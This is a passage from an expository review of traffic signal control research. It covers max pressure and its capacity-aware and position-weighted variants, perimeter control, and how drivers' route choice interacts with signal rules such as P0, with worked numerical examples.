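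Most real grids also have both wide and narrow streets. In a second paper, *Efficacy of decentralized traffic signal controllers on stabilizing heterogeneous urban grid network* (2024), Gupta and colleagues gave the horizontal and vertical streets different capacities and compared two families of decentralized controllers, first in a simplified model and then in detailed simulations. Controllers that used both upstream and downstream congestion spread vehicles more evenly and were effective at all levels of congestion. This is consistent with the result of Gayah and colleagues, whose example adaptive signal responded only to upstream traffic. A controller that accounts for the road ahead can stop sending vehicles into a congested area before its roads fill.

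Max pressure subtracts the downstream queue from the upstream queue, but this is an imperfect safeguard on short roads. A 100-metre lane is full with 13 vehicles. If 40 others are waiting to enter it, the movement has a weight of 27, and the controller may keep the signal green although none of them can move forward.

Roundabouts have no controller and follow an even simpler local rule, under which entering drivers yield to those already on the ring. *Slower but Faster* (Dailisan, Akbarzadeh and Helbing, 2026) compares roundabouts with fixed-time signals, vehicle-actuated signals and two local rules in simulations of 16 intersections, first on a regular grid and then on an irregular version with some diagonal streets. One of the local rules, Analytic+, is a version of Lämmer and Helbing's controller. The other, AcoLight, ends a green when the vehicles it serves cannot move, and next serves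 any queue that has reached back to the previous intersection.

On the regular grid, roundabouts had the lowest delay at every level of demand. On the irregular grid, they did well until demand averaged about 3.1 times the base level, or about 4,500 vehicles an hour, when traffic abruptly broke down. At three times the base level, with an extra ten-minute surge every twenty minutes, only 29 to 65 per cent of vehicles finished their trips. The rings filled up, drivers could not find gaps to enter, and the uneven street layout overloaded some entries more than others. The two local signal rules kept the network on the rising part of the curve, with average delays of at most 67 and 86 seconds, while delay under the fixed-time plan reached 611 seconds.

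The simulated drivers could not change route, so the experiment leaves out rerouting, the response that helped most in heavy congestion in the study by Gayah and colleagues. It also covers only cars on made-up streets. But Dailisan and colleagues report that rush-hour saturation at roundabouts is a real problem in Switzerland. Ostermundigen has replaced three roundabouts with signals that respond to traffic, and Lucerne plans to replace seven.

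## Rules for full roads

Because max pressure counts vehicles and ignores road space, it can give a green light to drivers whose road ahead is full. To prevent this, some researchers have kept control local to each signal and changed what the signal measures. Others have added a controller that limits the traffic in a district.

### Comparing queues with the space for them

The simplest correction divides each queue by the number of vehicles its road can hold. A full road then counts as 1, whatever its length, and no road can count for more, so a movement into a full road never has a weight above zero.

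In the last section's example, 40 vehicles were waiting to enter a 100-metre lane that was full with 13. Suppose those 40 are the north–south traffic at an intersection and fill their own 300-metre lane. On the east–west street, 20 vehicles are waiting on a 300-metre lane, and the 300-metre lane ahead of them has 4. All the vehicles go straight, and the saturation flows are equal.

| Rule | North–south weight | East–west weight | Street that gets green |
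|---|---|---|---|
| Plain max pressure | 40 − 13 = 27 | 20 − 4 = 16 | North–south |
| Queue divided by capacity | 1 − 1 = 0 | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 | East–west |

If the short lane stayed full, the plain rule would not change the light until 12 more vehicles had joined the east–west queue.

Gregoire, Qian and colleagues (2013) proved in *Capacity-aware back-pressure traffic signal control* that plain max pressure can waste green time in this way. They wanted a rule to be *work-conserving*, meaning that some vehicle always crosses if any vehicle at the intersection could. Dividing each queue by its lane's capacity achieves this, but in light traffic it can give green to the smaller queue even when neither road is short of space. For example, 2 vehicles fill 15 per cent of a 100-metre lane and 4 vehicles fill 10 per cent of a 300-metre lane, so the 2 vehicles get green.

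They therefore proposed a curve that treats all roads alike when they are nearly empty and rises more steeply as they fill. If a road has room for $R$ vehicles and holds $x$, its pressure is

$$P(x) = \min\left\{1,\ \frac{\dfrac{x}{R_\infty} + \left(2-\dfrac{R}{R_\infty}\right)\left(\dfrac{x}{R}\right)^m}{1+\left(\dfrac{x}{R}\right)^{m-1}}\right\}.$$

Here $m$ is a setting greater than 1, and $R_\infty$ is a setting larger than the capacity of any road. When $x$ is small, the terms with powers of $x/R$ are nearly 0, so the pressure is close to $x/R_\infty$ on every road. When the road is full, the pressure is 1. With $m=4$ and $R_\infty=500$, the 2 vehicles on the short lane give a pressure of 0.005 and the 4 on the long lane give 0.008, so the larger group gets green. At the intersection in the table, east–west still gets green, by 0.13 to 0.

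This rule is provably work-conserving. If a phase would move no vehicles, each of its movements either has no vehicles waiting or leads to a full road. Both kinds of movement have zero weight, so the phase has zero pressure. The rule also sets negative weights to zero, so a phase that would move vehicles has at least as much pressure, and the controller breaks ties in its favour.

This guarantee covers one intersection at one moment, and a phase that moves a single vehicle satisfies it. The guarantee does not show that queues stay bounded across the network. The original stability theorem applies again only if every road stays far from full.

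Gregoire and colleagues simulated a morning rush in a town with homes in the north and workplaces in the south. With 10,000 inhabitants, their rule, plain max pressure and an unoptimized fixed cycle performed about equally. With 27,000, the two pressure rules still performed about equally, and both did better than the fixed cycle. Their rule outperformed plain max pressure only with 33,000 and 39,000 inhabitants, when roads filled up. In one of these runs, plain max pressure kept giving green to a left turn into a full one-lane road while drivers going straight had space ahead.

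Hao and colleagues (2020) kept the plain weight and added a correction. As Al Asif and colleagues describe it, the controller lowers the weight if the road ahead has too little room for all the vehicles that a green could send, and raises it otherwise. In both cases, the change is the free space multiplied by a setting $\gamma$. A completely full road has no free space and so gets no penalty, which means the north–south weight in the table would stay at 27. The east–west weight would rise by $36\gamma$, because the road ahead has 36 free places, so east–west would get green only if $\gamma$ were above about 0.31. Hao and colleagues proved stability for their rule and found less spillback in simulations.

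Free space can also limit how long a green lasts. *Real-time decentralized traffic signal control for congested urban networks considering queue spillbacks* (Noaeen, Mohajerpoor and colleagues, 2021) describes a controller that estimates how long each movement can discharge at its full rate, given its queue and the free space on the road ahead. If that road has room for 5 vehicles and one crosses every two seconds, a green longer than 10 seconds doesn't help that movement. The method needs no communication between controllers.

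### Where on the road the vehicles are

A half-empty road can still block an intersection if its vehicles are all at the end nearest the intersection, for example after an accident halfway along. Li and Jabari (2018), in *Position weighted backpressure intersection control for urban networks*, therefore weighted each vehicle by its position. On a road leading to the signal, the weight rises linearly from 0 at the far end to 1 at the stop line. On the road ahead, it falls linearly from 1 just past the intersection to 0 at the next signal.

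Suppose 20 vehicles are on the road ahead, which has room for 40. The controller subtracts 15 if they fill the half nearest the intersection and 5 if they fill the other half. Plain max pressure would subtract 20 in both cases. The controller also multiplies each weight by the predicted flow across the intersection in current traffic, rather than by the saturation flow. A movement whose next road is blocked at the entrance therefore gets a weight of zero.

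Researchers compared four kinds of signal control in a simulation of part of Abu Dhabi with 11 signalized intersections. The table shows how high demand at each entrance was when delay began to rise steeply.

| Control | Vehicles per hour |
|---|---|
| Fixed-time, with optimized offsets | 1,225 |
| Plain max pressure | 1,555 |
| Capacity-aware rule of Gregoire and colleagues | 1,570 |
| Position-weighted rule | 1,620 |

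Plain max pressure accounted for most of the gain over fixed timings. Adding capacity to the rule raised the limit by only 1 per cent, and adding position raised it by 4 per cent. Position weighting made much more difference after an accident. When a simulated accident closed two of three lanes for an hour at a demand of 1,200, the network recovered quickly under the position-weighted rule but gridlocked under the other three kinds of control. Its counts included the queue between the accident and the intersection behind it, so the signal at that intersection stopped sending vehicles there.

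The position-weighted rule did not prevent gridlock altogether. At the demand where each rule reached its limit, the network locked after about seven hours under this rule and about six under the other two pressure rules.

The rule needs the position of every vehicle, which few cities can measure. Al Asif and colleagues report that a later version estimates positions from detectors at the two ends of each road and performs almost as well.

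### What the stability proof concedes

Li and Jabari also proved that their rule is stable when the roads inside the network have limited space. Queues on those roads are always bounded, even in gridlock, because each lane can hold only so many vehicles. Excess traffic instead builds up at the entrances, where the model lets any number of vehicles wait. According to the theorem, their rule keeps these entrance queues bounded whenever some signal timing could.

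The theorem's guarantee for the area inside assumes that the area outside has unlimited room, so vehicles waiting there block nobody in the model. In a city, they would stand on the streets of the next district, where they could cause the spillback that the rule is meant to prevent.

The proof also makes a strong assumption. It compares the rule with another timing, which it assumes would make queues tend to fall whatever the present traffic. This assumption fails when a long queue is waiting at an entrance and the first road inside is full, because no timing can let anyone in at that moment and the queue outside grows. The theorem is therefore weaker evidence about a jammed network than about one whose entrance roads rarely fill. In the extreme case that Li and Jabari describe, a network starts in gridlock, so its feasible demand is zero and the theorem guarantees nothing.

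### When more traffic serves fewer drivers

Once demand exceeds capacity, some queue must grow under any rule, but the network could still serve traffic at its maximum rate. In *Traffic control which maximises network throughput*, Smith, Iryo and colleagues (2019) found two simple networks that instead served less traffic as demand rose further beyond capacity. This happened under smooth versions of both max pressure and P0, an older local rule that the next section explains.

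A single intersection shows how this can happen under max pressure. A one-way street crosses a two-way street, whose two directions get green together. Each direction brings 900 vehicles an hour, every stream has a saturation flow of 1,800 vehicles an hour, and all the traffic leaves the area. Ignoring lost time, an even split of the green lets the intersection also serve 900 vehicles an hour from the one-way street.

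If more traffic arrives on the one-way street, max pressure keeps the pressures of the two phases roughly equal, so the one-way queue stays about as long as the other two queues combined. The table shows the green share that produces this balance.

| Arriving on the one-way street, per hour | Its share of green | Served there | Served on the two-way street | Total served |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 50 per cent | 900 | 1,800 | 2,700 |
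| 1,200 | 56 per cent | 1,000 | 1,600 | 2,600 |
| 1,800 | 67 per cent | 1,200 | 1,200 | 2,400 |

Each second of green moves twice as many vehicles on the two-way street as on the one-way street, because the two-way street has two streams. The two-way street still loses green time to the long queue on the one-way street.

Smith and colleagues suggested letting the signals respond as usual until demand reaches a chosen level $K$, then holding the green times that the rule sets at $K$. In the example, with $K$ at 900 vehicles an hour on the one-way street, the split stays even and the intersection serves 2,700 vehicles however many arrive. They showed that this change maximizes long-run throughput in both of their networks, for any steady demand and for both rules.

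The repair gives up some of max pressure's advantages. An engineer has to know $K$ in advance, and the system has to detect when demand has passed it, although roadside detectors count only the vehicles that get through. The frozen timings are a fixed-time plan, which may be wrong if the next surge comes from another direction. They also put all the queue growth on the overloaded street. With 1,800 arrivals an hour, that street's queue grows by 900 vehicles an hour, compared with 600 under max pressure, although total growth at the intersection is 900 instead of 1,200.

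### Holding a district near its peak

Gregoire and colleagues concluded that above capacity, signals in the same congested area probably need joint control, because full roads make their decisions interdependent. They also warned that the computation for joint control grows exponentially with the number of intersections. Perimeter control avoids this by using only the total number of vehicles in the district. The macroscopic fundamental diagram gives the number at which traffic flow peaks, and signals at the entrances restrict entry to keep the district near that number.

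Keyvan-Ekbatani, Gao and colleagues (2019), in *Traffic-responsive signals combined with perimeter control*, used a feedback rule that needs no forecast of demand. Every 90 seconds, the controller estimates the number of vehicles inside, $n(k)$, and sets the permitted inflow $q(k)$, in vehicles per hour, by adjusting the last one:

$$q(k) = q(k-1) - a\,\big[n(k)-n(k-1)\big] + b\,\big[\hat n - n(k)\big].$$

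The target $\hat n$ is the count at the peak of the curve. The $a$ term depends on how fast the count is changing, and the $b$ term depends on its distance from the target. They used $a=20$ and $b=5$. If the count rises from 560 to 580 with a target of 550, the permitted inflow falls by $20\times20+5\times30=550$ vehicles an hour. If the count then drops back to 560, the inflow rises by 350, although the count is still above the target.

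The controller divides the inflow among the entrances and converts each share into green time. An entrance that may admit 600 vehicles an hour and has a saturation flow of 1,800 gets 30 seconds of green in a 90-second cycle. Green time taken from an entrance goes to other phases at the same intersection.

They tested the rule in a simulation of central Chania, with gates on eight approaches and the same three kinds of signal inside as in the last section's runs. They simulated each kind ten times with perimeter control and ten times without. The target was 550 vehicles with fixed timings and 600 with the two adaptive rules.

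Perimeter control cut average delay by 52 per cent when combined with proportional greens and by 51 per cent when combined with SCATS, compared with fixed timings alone. Results also varied much less between runs. Even the worst run of perimeter control with fixed timings served more traffic at the height of the rush than the best run of SCATS alone.

In the group's earlier Chania runs, perimeter control with fixed timings had already roughly halved delay, so the adaptive signals seem to reduce average delay only a little further. Their clearer benefit was at the boundary, where fewer vehicles had to wait and entry was restricted for less time because the centre could hold more vehicles at its peak.

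The benefit of perimeter control depended on demand. At 80 per cent of the original demand, the adaptive signals kept the centre near its peak without gates. At 110 per cent, the centre became oversaturated under all three kinds of signal unless the gates limited entry. Neither adaptive rule used measurements of the road ahead, so the experiment does not show how much perimeter control would add to max pressure or to a position-weighted rule.

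### Who waits at the boundary

Perimeter control moves a queue from the district to its edge. Suppose the district in Daganzo's reservoir model from the last section completes 6,000 trips an hour with 1,000 vehicles inside and none with 4,000. It starts with 1,000 vehicles, and 7,000 more try to enter each hour. Without gates, traffic in the district stops after about 58 minutes. With gates that hold the count at 1,000, the district keeps completing 6,000 trips an hour, and after an hour 1,000 vehicles are waiting outside. The last of them gets in ten minutes later.

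In this example, most drivers who wait are better off than they would be in a locked district. Keyvan-Ekbatani and colleagues cite Daganzo's finding that holding vehicles back can reduce delay over the whole rush period, even for those held. But drivers who begin their trips inside the district benefit from the faster streets without waiting at a gate, and drivers who only want to cross a boundary road can get stuck behind the queue. In single file, 1,000 vehicles take up 7.5 kilometres, or more than 900 metres at each of eight gates, enough to block several intersections. The Chania model counted vehicles that could not enter the simulated network as a "virtual queue", which does not block other traffic. Perimeter control generally lengthened this queue, although adaptive signals inside shortened it again.

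When the neighbouring district is also busy, the controller has to determine which district's streets fill. Tsitsokas, Kouvelas and Geroliminis (2022), in *Two-layer adaptive signal control framework for large-scale dynamically-congested networks*, point out that the best result for a city might come from letting one region become congested to protect another. They also note that queues at the gates spread traffic less evenly, which weakens the relationship between vehicle count and flow on which perimeter control depends.

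### Max pressure at some intersections only

Tsitsokas and colleagues combined max pressure signals with perimeter control in a simulation of central Barcelona, with 565 signalized intersections and roads that can fill up. The max pressure signals divided queues by road capacity and kept a fixed cycle, changing each green by at most five seconds per cycle. The combination did better than either method alone in both moderate and heavy congestion.

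They also tested max pressure at only some of the intersections, without perimeter control. Their method ranked intersections by how full the approaches were on average, how much the queues differed between approaches, and how often an approach was nearly full. An earlier paper, Tsitsokas, Kouvelas and Geroliminis (2021), *Efficient Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control for Large-Scale Congested Urban Networks*, had tried a similar selection on the same streets. The table shows the reduction in total travel time, including time spent waiting to enter, compared with fixed timings.

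| Intersections with max pressure | 2021 study | 2022 study, moderate congestion |
|---|---|---|
| A selected tenth | 18.2 per cent | 14.5 per cent |
| A selected quarter | 22.7 per cent | 18.8 per cent |
| All | 26.3 per cent | 10.6 per cent |

In the 2022 study, using max pressure at every intersection worked less well than using it at a well-chosen quarter of them. In heavy congestion, max pressure everywhere gave practically no improvement, while the better partial layouts saved 3 to 7 per cent. Tsitsokas and colleagues infer that many signals, each improving traffic around its own intersection, can together worsen traffic across the network.

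The selection also had an advantage that a real city would lack, because its designers could try many weights for each criterion in the simulator and keep the best. Weights chosen for moderate congestion did no better than a random selection in heavy congestion, so the researchers had to choose new ones. Even with the new weights, their selection did worse than some random ones.

The two studies reached different conclusions about whether using max pressure everywhere is best, possibly because they modeled drivers' routes differently. In the 2021 study, the turning ratios came from a simulation of the fixed timings, so drivers did not respond to the new signals. In the 2022 study, the model recalculated the quickest routes every 15 minutes and sent drivers along them.

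## When drivers change route in response to the signals

The stability theorem for max pressure assumes fixed turning ratios, so it does not cover drivers who change route. Such rerouting may explain why the two Barcelona studies disagreed. On real streets, a longer green makes a road faster, which attracts drivers from other roads, and the controller then responds to the added traffic. This feedback can halve the combined traffic that two roads carry, even when the control rule divides green time sensibly at every intersection.

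### User equilibrium

Traffic engineers usually assume that drivers settle into a *user equilibrium*, a pattern of route choices in which no driver can save time by switching route. As Wardrop stated the condition in 1952, journey times are equal on all the routes drivers use, and no unused route is quicker. If two roads lead to the same place and one is a minute quicker when both are empty, drivers crowd onto the quicker road until its queue delays them by a minute.

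Nobody has to plan this outcome. Satsukawa, Iryo and colleagues (2025), in *Adjustment process of decentralised signal control policies with route choices*, treat it as the end point of a process in which some drivers on slower routes move to quicker ones each day. The speed of this adjustment is uncertain because, as Smith and Mounce (2011) point out in *A splitting rate model of traffic re-routeing and traffic control*, it is unclear how many drivers will switch for a given difference in travel time.

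### When green follows traffic

Michael Smith's *Traffic control and route-choice; a simple example* (1979) uses two routes that meet at a signal to show that Webster's method can severely reduce a network's capacity when drivers choose their own routes.

Suppose the short route has a saturation flow of 1,800 vehicles an hour and the wider, long route has 3,600. The long route takes a minute more when both are empty. Each has its own signal phase, and no time is lost between phases. Demand is 2,400 vehicles an hour, which the long route could carry alone with two thirds of the green.

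Every night, a controller resets the green times by Webster's rule, using that day's counts of arriving traffic. At first, 900 vehicles an hour take the short route and 1,500 take the long one. The flow ratios are 0.5 and 0.42, so the short route gets 55 per cent of the green time and both routes run at 92 per cent of capacity. With a 60-second cycle, Webster's delay formula gives average waits of about 29 seconds on the short route and 25 on the long one. Even with the longer wait, the short route is almost a minute quicker, so drivers move to it, and the next reset gives it more green time.

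| Vehicles an hour on the short route | On the long route | Green for the short route | Vehicles served in an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 | 1,500 | 55 per cent | 2,400 |
| 1,200 | 1,200 | 67 per cent | 2,400 |
| 1,500 | 900 | 77 per cent | 2,215 |
| 1,800 | 600 | 86 per cent | 2,057 |
| 2,400 | 0 | 100 per cent | 1,800 |

Growing queues do not stop drivers from shifting to the short route. With 1,500 vehicles there, both routes receive 8 per cent more traffic than they can discharge. Equisaturation makes the waits equal, so a driver who arrives after an hour of this waits five minutes on either road, and the short route is still a minute quicker.

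Eventually everyone takes the short route, and its queue grows by 600 vehicles an hour, although the two roads together could have carried everyone. If the controller had to give the long route at least 5 per cent of the green, the signal would serve 1,890 vehicles an hour, barely half of what it could.

The same loop can arise with fixed-time signals. Jiang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Performative Control Approach to Day-to-Day Traffic Signal Retiming*, report that most city signals still run fixed-time plans, which engineers update only every three to five years. An engineer who counts the traffic, retimes the signal with Webster's method and repeats this three years later creates the loop more slowly. Jiang and colleagues distinguish a timing that is best for the traffic it produces from one that is best after accounting for the traffic each alternative would produce. For example,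 if everyone takes the short route, giving that route all the green is the best response to the day's counts, and it produces the same counts the next day.

One method tries small random changes to the signal timings in a simulator that lets drivers reroute, then moves the real timings a little in the better direction each day. In a model of downtown Denver where people also decided each day whether to drive at all, it led to less congestion and served more trips than both an unchanged plan and other responsive methods.

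### Two identical roads

Equisaturation can also cause problems when neither road is shorter or wider. Smith and Mounce considered two identical routes that meet at a signal, which keeps their degrees of saturation equal. A busier road takes longer to drive, which encourages drivers to spread across both routes. But it also gets more green, and at equal saturation the approach with more green has the shorter wait, which encourages drivers to concentrate on it.

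If $s$ is the saturation flow of each road and $T$ is the total traffic, an even split is stable only while

$$T < s - \frac{4B}{As},$$

where $A$ measures how much each additional vehicle slows the road and $B$ is a constant of 0.45 from Webster's formula. Suppose $s$ is 30 vehicles a minute, and each additional vehicle per minute adds 0.01 minutes to the drive. The limit is then 24 vehicles a minute, or 1,440 an hour.

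Suppose chance puts 60 per cent of drivers on one road. The model counts only the waits caused by random arrivals.

| Total traffic an hour | Extra driving time on the busier road | Time saved at its signal | What drivers do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,080 | 2.2 seconds | 1.1 seconds | Drift back to an even split |
| 1,620 | 3.2 seconds | 6.8 seconds | Crowd onto the busier road |

At 1,620 vehicles an hour, a small chance difference in timing determines which road ends up with nearly all the traffic. Even at 1,080, traffic would concentrate on one road if more than about 85 per cent of drivers started there. No capacity is lost here, because both roads can discharge the same amount of traffic, but an engineer could not predict which road's residents would get the heavy traffic.

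### P0 and the delay that keeps drivers on the wide road

Smith's analysis also suggested a rule, *P0*, that avoids the loss of capacity. For each phase, the controller multiplies each approach's saturation flow by the average delay there and adds up the products. It then shifts green time towards the phase with the higher total until the totals are equal. The rule needs only measurements from the controller's own intersection.

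In the two-road example, P0 is satisfied when

$$1{,}800\,b_1 = 3{,}600\,b_2,$$

where $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the delays on the short and long routes. The wait on the short route must therefore be twice the wait on the long one. Drivers stop switching when the short route's wait is longer by exactly the minute it saves, so $b_1 = b_2 + 60$. Only one pair of delays meets both conditions, 120 seconds on the short route and 60 on the long one.

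Demand then determines the green shares. At 2,400 vehicles an hour, the short route's share $G_1$ must satisfy $1{,}800\,G_1 + 3{,}600\,(1-G_1) = 2{,}400$, so the short route gets two thirds of the green and the long route gets one third. Each route carries 1,200 vehicles an hour. If demand rises to 3,000, the short route gets one third of the green and carries 600 vehicles an hour, while the long route gets two thirds and carries 2,400. The delays stay at 120 and 60 seconds for demand up to 3,600 vehicles an hour, the most the network can carry.

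In this network, P0 amounts to dividing the green in proportion to the queues, so the controller does not need data on the demand or the length of either road. At 2,400 vehicles an hour, 40 vehicles wait on the short route and 20 on the long one, so the short route gets two thirds of the green and the long route gets one third.

Suppose too many drivers take the short route and queues grow until the waits are 160 seconds there and 80 on the long route. The 80-second difference is more than the minute the short route saves, so drivers move to the long route, where each second of green lets twice as many vehicles through. If the waits fall to 100 and 50 seconds, the difference is less than a minute and some drivers return. Under equisaturation, the difference stays near zero however long the queues get, so drivers never start moving to the long route.

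The delay therefore keeps drivers on the wide road, which the network needs them to use. Without the delay, the short route would again be a minute quicker for everyone, and drivers would switch to it.

### Why the rule works in larger networks

Smith, Iryo and colleagues (2022) proved in *Zero-queue traffic control, using green-times and prices together* that P0 maximizes capacity in any network with point queues and steady demand. This means that if some combination of routes and greens can carry the demand, then there are routes, greens and delays that carry it while satisfying both user equilibrium and P0.

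The proof starts with a planning problem that has no queues, which is to find a combination of routes and greens that carries the demand with the least total driving time. In the two-road example, the solution puts 1,200 drivers on the short route, the most possible.

If the short route could discharge one more vehicle, one driver could move there from the long route. That would free enough green on the long route for another half a vehicle on the short one, which would free green for another quarter, and so on. In total, two drivers could switch and save a minute each, so the extra capacity would save 120 seconds. The same reasoning gives 60 seconds for extra capacity on the long route, and these two savings equal the P0 delays.

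Economists call such values *shadow prices*. When drivers experience them as delays, they have no reason to leave the planner's routes. A second of green adds capacity in proportion to the saturation flow, so its worth is proportional to the saturation flow times the delay. In the best plan, moving green from one phase to another gains nothing, so these products must be equal across phases, which is the P0 condition.

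The proof shows that a suitable equilibrium exists, but not that a city would reach it. *Traffic control and route choice; capacity maximization and stability* (Smith, Liu and Mounce, 2015) addressed this with a model of day-to-day changes. Each day, some drivers may switch to a route that was quicker the day before, and some green time may move to a phase that had more P0 pressure the day before. The model treats red time as imaginary traffic, so a road with a saturation flow of 1,800 vehicles an hour that is red for a third of the time is treated as carrying an extra 600 vehicles an hour.

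This makes it possible to write a single quantity that both kinds of move reduce, roughly the delay that accumulates as vehicles and red time are added to each road bit by bit. It plays the same role as the sum of squared queues in the max pressure proof. It also grows without limit as any road approaches capacity, so a network that starts below capacity stays below it. In one version of the model, the routes and green times also converge to equilibrium. Smith, Liu and Mounce note that no similar result is possible for equisaturation, under which drivers and signals can together push the network towards its limits. The proof assumes steady demand, no lost time, and delays that depend smoothly on traffic and red time.

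### Max pressure with drivers who choose

Max pressure multiplies saturation flow by the queue, while P0 multiplies it by the delay. The difference matters because a road with little green time can have a short queue but a long delay.

Suppose demand in the two-road example falls to 2,000 vehicles an hour. The network can carry this demand with a queue on both roads only if 1,600 vehicles take the short route and 400 take the long one. With P0's waits of 120 and 60 seconds, about 53 vehicles queue on the short route and 7 on the long one. The road beyond the signal is empty, so max pressure subtracts no downstream queue, and it counts the long route's queue double because that route has twice the saturation flow. It compares 53 with about 13 and takes green away from the long route, which has only a ninth of it. Longer waits would not reverse this, because the long route carries a quarter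 as much traffic as the short one and its drivers always wait less, which keeps its pressure below half of the short route's.

The 2015 paper by Smith, Liu and Mounce gives a published proof of failure on a slightly larger network. Four routes join the same origin and destination and meet at one signal. Route 1 is the shortest, with a saturation flow of 2 vehicles a second, and has phase 1 to itself. Routes 2, 3 and 4 are progressively longer, have a saturation flow of 1 each, and share phase 2. Phase 1 must get at least 3/7 of the green, as a town might require for its main shopping street. The most the network can carry is

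$$2\times\tfrac{3}{7} + 3\times\tfrac{4}{7} = \tfrac{18}{7} \approx 2.57 \text{ vehicles a second.}$$

Their version of max pressure shifts green time gradually to the phase with the higher pressure, whereas the original gives that phase all of it at once. The gradual shift makes a steady balance easier to reach. They prove that no balance exists if demand is between 2 and 18/7.

Suppose there were one. Demand is more than route 1 can carry alone, so some drivers use a longer route. In user equilibrium, the wait on route 1 must make up for its shorter drive, so it is longer than the wait on any other route. The wait on a road is its queue divided by its discharge rate, which is the saturation flow times the green share. Writing $Q_i$ for the queues and $G_1$ and $G_2$ for the green shares of the two phases, this means that

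$$\frac{Q_i}{G_2} < \frac{Q_1}{2G_1}\quad\text{for routes 2, 3 and 4.}$$

Multiplying by $G_2$ and adding the three inequalities gives

$$Q_2+Q_3+Q_4 < \frac{3}{2}\cdot\frac{G_2}{G_1}\,Q_1 \le \frac{3}{2}\cdot\frac{4}{3}\,Q_1 = 2Q_1 .$$

The second step uses the limit on green time, which keeps $G_2/G_1$ at or below 4/3. The left side of the inequality is the pressure of phase 2 and the right side is the pressure of phase 1, so phase 1 always has the higher pressure and the controller keeps moving green to it. Even with all the green, phase 1 can serve only 2 vehicles a second, which is less than the demand, so the queue grows.

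When demand is 2.5 vehicles a second and the longer routes take 30, 40 and 50 seconds more than route 1, P0 balances with each phase getting half of the green.

| Route | Vehicles a second | Wait | Queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 120 seconds | 120 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 90 seconds | 45 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 80 seconds | 40 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 70 seconds | 35 |

Every driver's trip takes 120 seconds longer than it would on an empty route 1. The P0 totals are equal, at $2\times120=240$ for phase 1 and $90+80+70=240$ for phase 2. Max pressure would instead compare 240 with 120 and move green to phase 1, although each second it moves lets one fewer vehicle through the signal.

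The proof depends on the limit on green time, because without it the controller could balance the pressures by giving phase 2 more than 4/7 of the green. The same argument applies to the version of max pressure by Le and colleagues that gives every phase a share of each cycle, but only for demands between 2.5 and 18/7.

Results on other small networks are similar. In the 2019 paper on throughput beyond capacity, Smith and colleagues also found a network with route choice where smoothed max pressure fails to maximize throughput even when demand is feasible, while P0 succeeds. *Backpressure or no backpressure?* (2024), by Smith and Mounce, examines the effect of subtracting the downstream queue, which the max pressure proof for fixed routes relies on. On one simple network where drivers choose their routes, subtracting it increased delays at equilibrium and reduced capacity.

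These examples use networks with one or a few signals and drivers who respond perfectly to differences in travel time. They show that max pressure can lose capacity, but not how often it would in a real city, where most drivers have many routes and the signals interact.

### Where P0 falls short

P0 can lose capacity when queues take up road space. Smith, Viti and colleagues (2023), in *With spatial queueing, the P0 responsive traffic signal control policy may fail*, gave an example where this happens even though every road has very large queue storage, so spillback is not the cause. Unlike in the point-queue model, a physical queue covers road that drivers would otherwise have to drive along. A line of 20 cars is about 150 metres long, which takes 11 seconds to drive at 50 kilometres an hour, so a driver who waits a minute in that queue loses only about 49 seconds compared with an empty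 road. P0 sets the signal according to the wait, but drivers choose routes according to the time lost, so the delays at which the signal settles may still give drivers a reason to change route. According to Satsukawa and colleagues, a modified rule can restore an equilibrium for any feasible demand under suitable conditions.

P0 can also produce unnecessary delay when demand is moderate. Satsukawa and colleagues studied two routes with saturation flows of 1 and 2 vehicles a second. The wider route takes 30 seconds longer. They raised demand in small steps up to the network's capacity and calculated every equilibrium at each step.

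With Webster's delay formula, everyone used the short route when traffic was light. The controller still gave some green to the empty long route, because the formula assigns a delay to a red light even when nobody is waiting. Near capacity, almost everyone used the long route, as the theory predicts. At around half of capacity, the same demand had two stable equilibria, one with everyone on the short route and one with drivers on both roads. Total travel time was higher when drivers used both roads.

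Which of the two equilibria occurred depended on earlier traffic conditions. As demand rose towards a peak, traffic stayed on the short route until that equilibrium disappeared, then jumped to the other. After the peak, drivers on the long route kept the pressure there high, so the signal kept giving it green and the drivers had no reason to leave. The network stayed in the slower state until demand fell well below the level at which the jump had occurred. Satsukawa and colleagues suggest directing drivers back to the shorter route after the peak, or combining P0 with perimeter control.

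The pattern depends on how delay grows with traffic. A common American travel-time formula gave only one equilibrium at each level of demand. Settings often used in Japan again gave two stable equilibria at moderate demand, each with nearly all the traffic on one road, but now the equilibrium on the long route was faster. An engineer could not tell from the control rule alone which equilibrium to encourage.

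### Charging drivers instead of making them wait

P0 does not minimize delay, even when it carries all the traffic. At 2,400 vehicles an hour in the two-road example, 60 vehicles are always waiting. Smith, Iryo and their co-workers proposed replacing the waits with a charge for leaving each road. The controller then balances saturation flow times price between the roads. With charges worth 120 seconds of a driver's time on the short route and 60 on the long one, the routes and greens stay the same and the queues disappear. If drivers value their time at 12 dollars an hour, these charges come to 40 and 20 cents.

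The table compares four arrangements. Extra time is how much longer trips take than if every driver took the short route and found it empty. It excludes the waits that random arrivals and ordinary red lights would add.

| Arrangement | Extra time for each hour of traffic |
|---|---|
| Equisaturation | Keeps growing, because the queue does |
| P0 | 80 vehicle-hours |
| Fixed greens, 60 per cent for the short route | 40 vehicle-hours |
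| P0 with prices | 20 vehicle-hours, plus the charges |

Fixed greens beat P0 here because they leave the long route with spare capacity and no queue, so a one-minute wait on the short route is enough to balance their travel times. But this timing can carry only 2,520 vehicles an hour, so an engineer has to know that demand will stay below that, whereas P0 adjusts by itself.

Smith and his co-workers proved that the priced rule maximizes capacity with no queues, first for steady demand and then for demand that varies over the day. The proofs assume that demand is the same every day, and the analysis assumes that all drivers value their time equally. To use the rule, a city would need an automatic way to charge every vehicle at every congested signal. Smith and his co-workers leave open what should happen when an accident causes a queue, and how to keep records of drivers' locations anonymous.

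### Braess's paradox and the price of anarchy

*Braess's paradox*, which Dietrich Braess described in 1968, is that adding a road to a network can make every driver's trip longer when drivers choose their own routes. *The Braess Paradox in Dynamic Traffic* (2022) illustrates it with six cars that travel from A to B through either C or D. Suppose roads A–C and D–B each take 10 minutes per car on that road, and A–D and C–B each take 50 minutes plus one minute per car. Three cars take each route, and every trip takes $30+53=83$ minutes.

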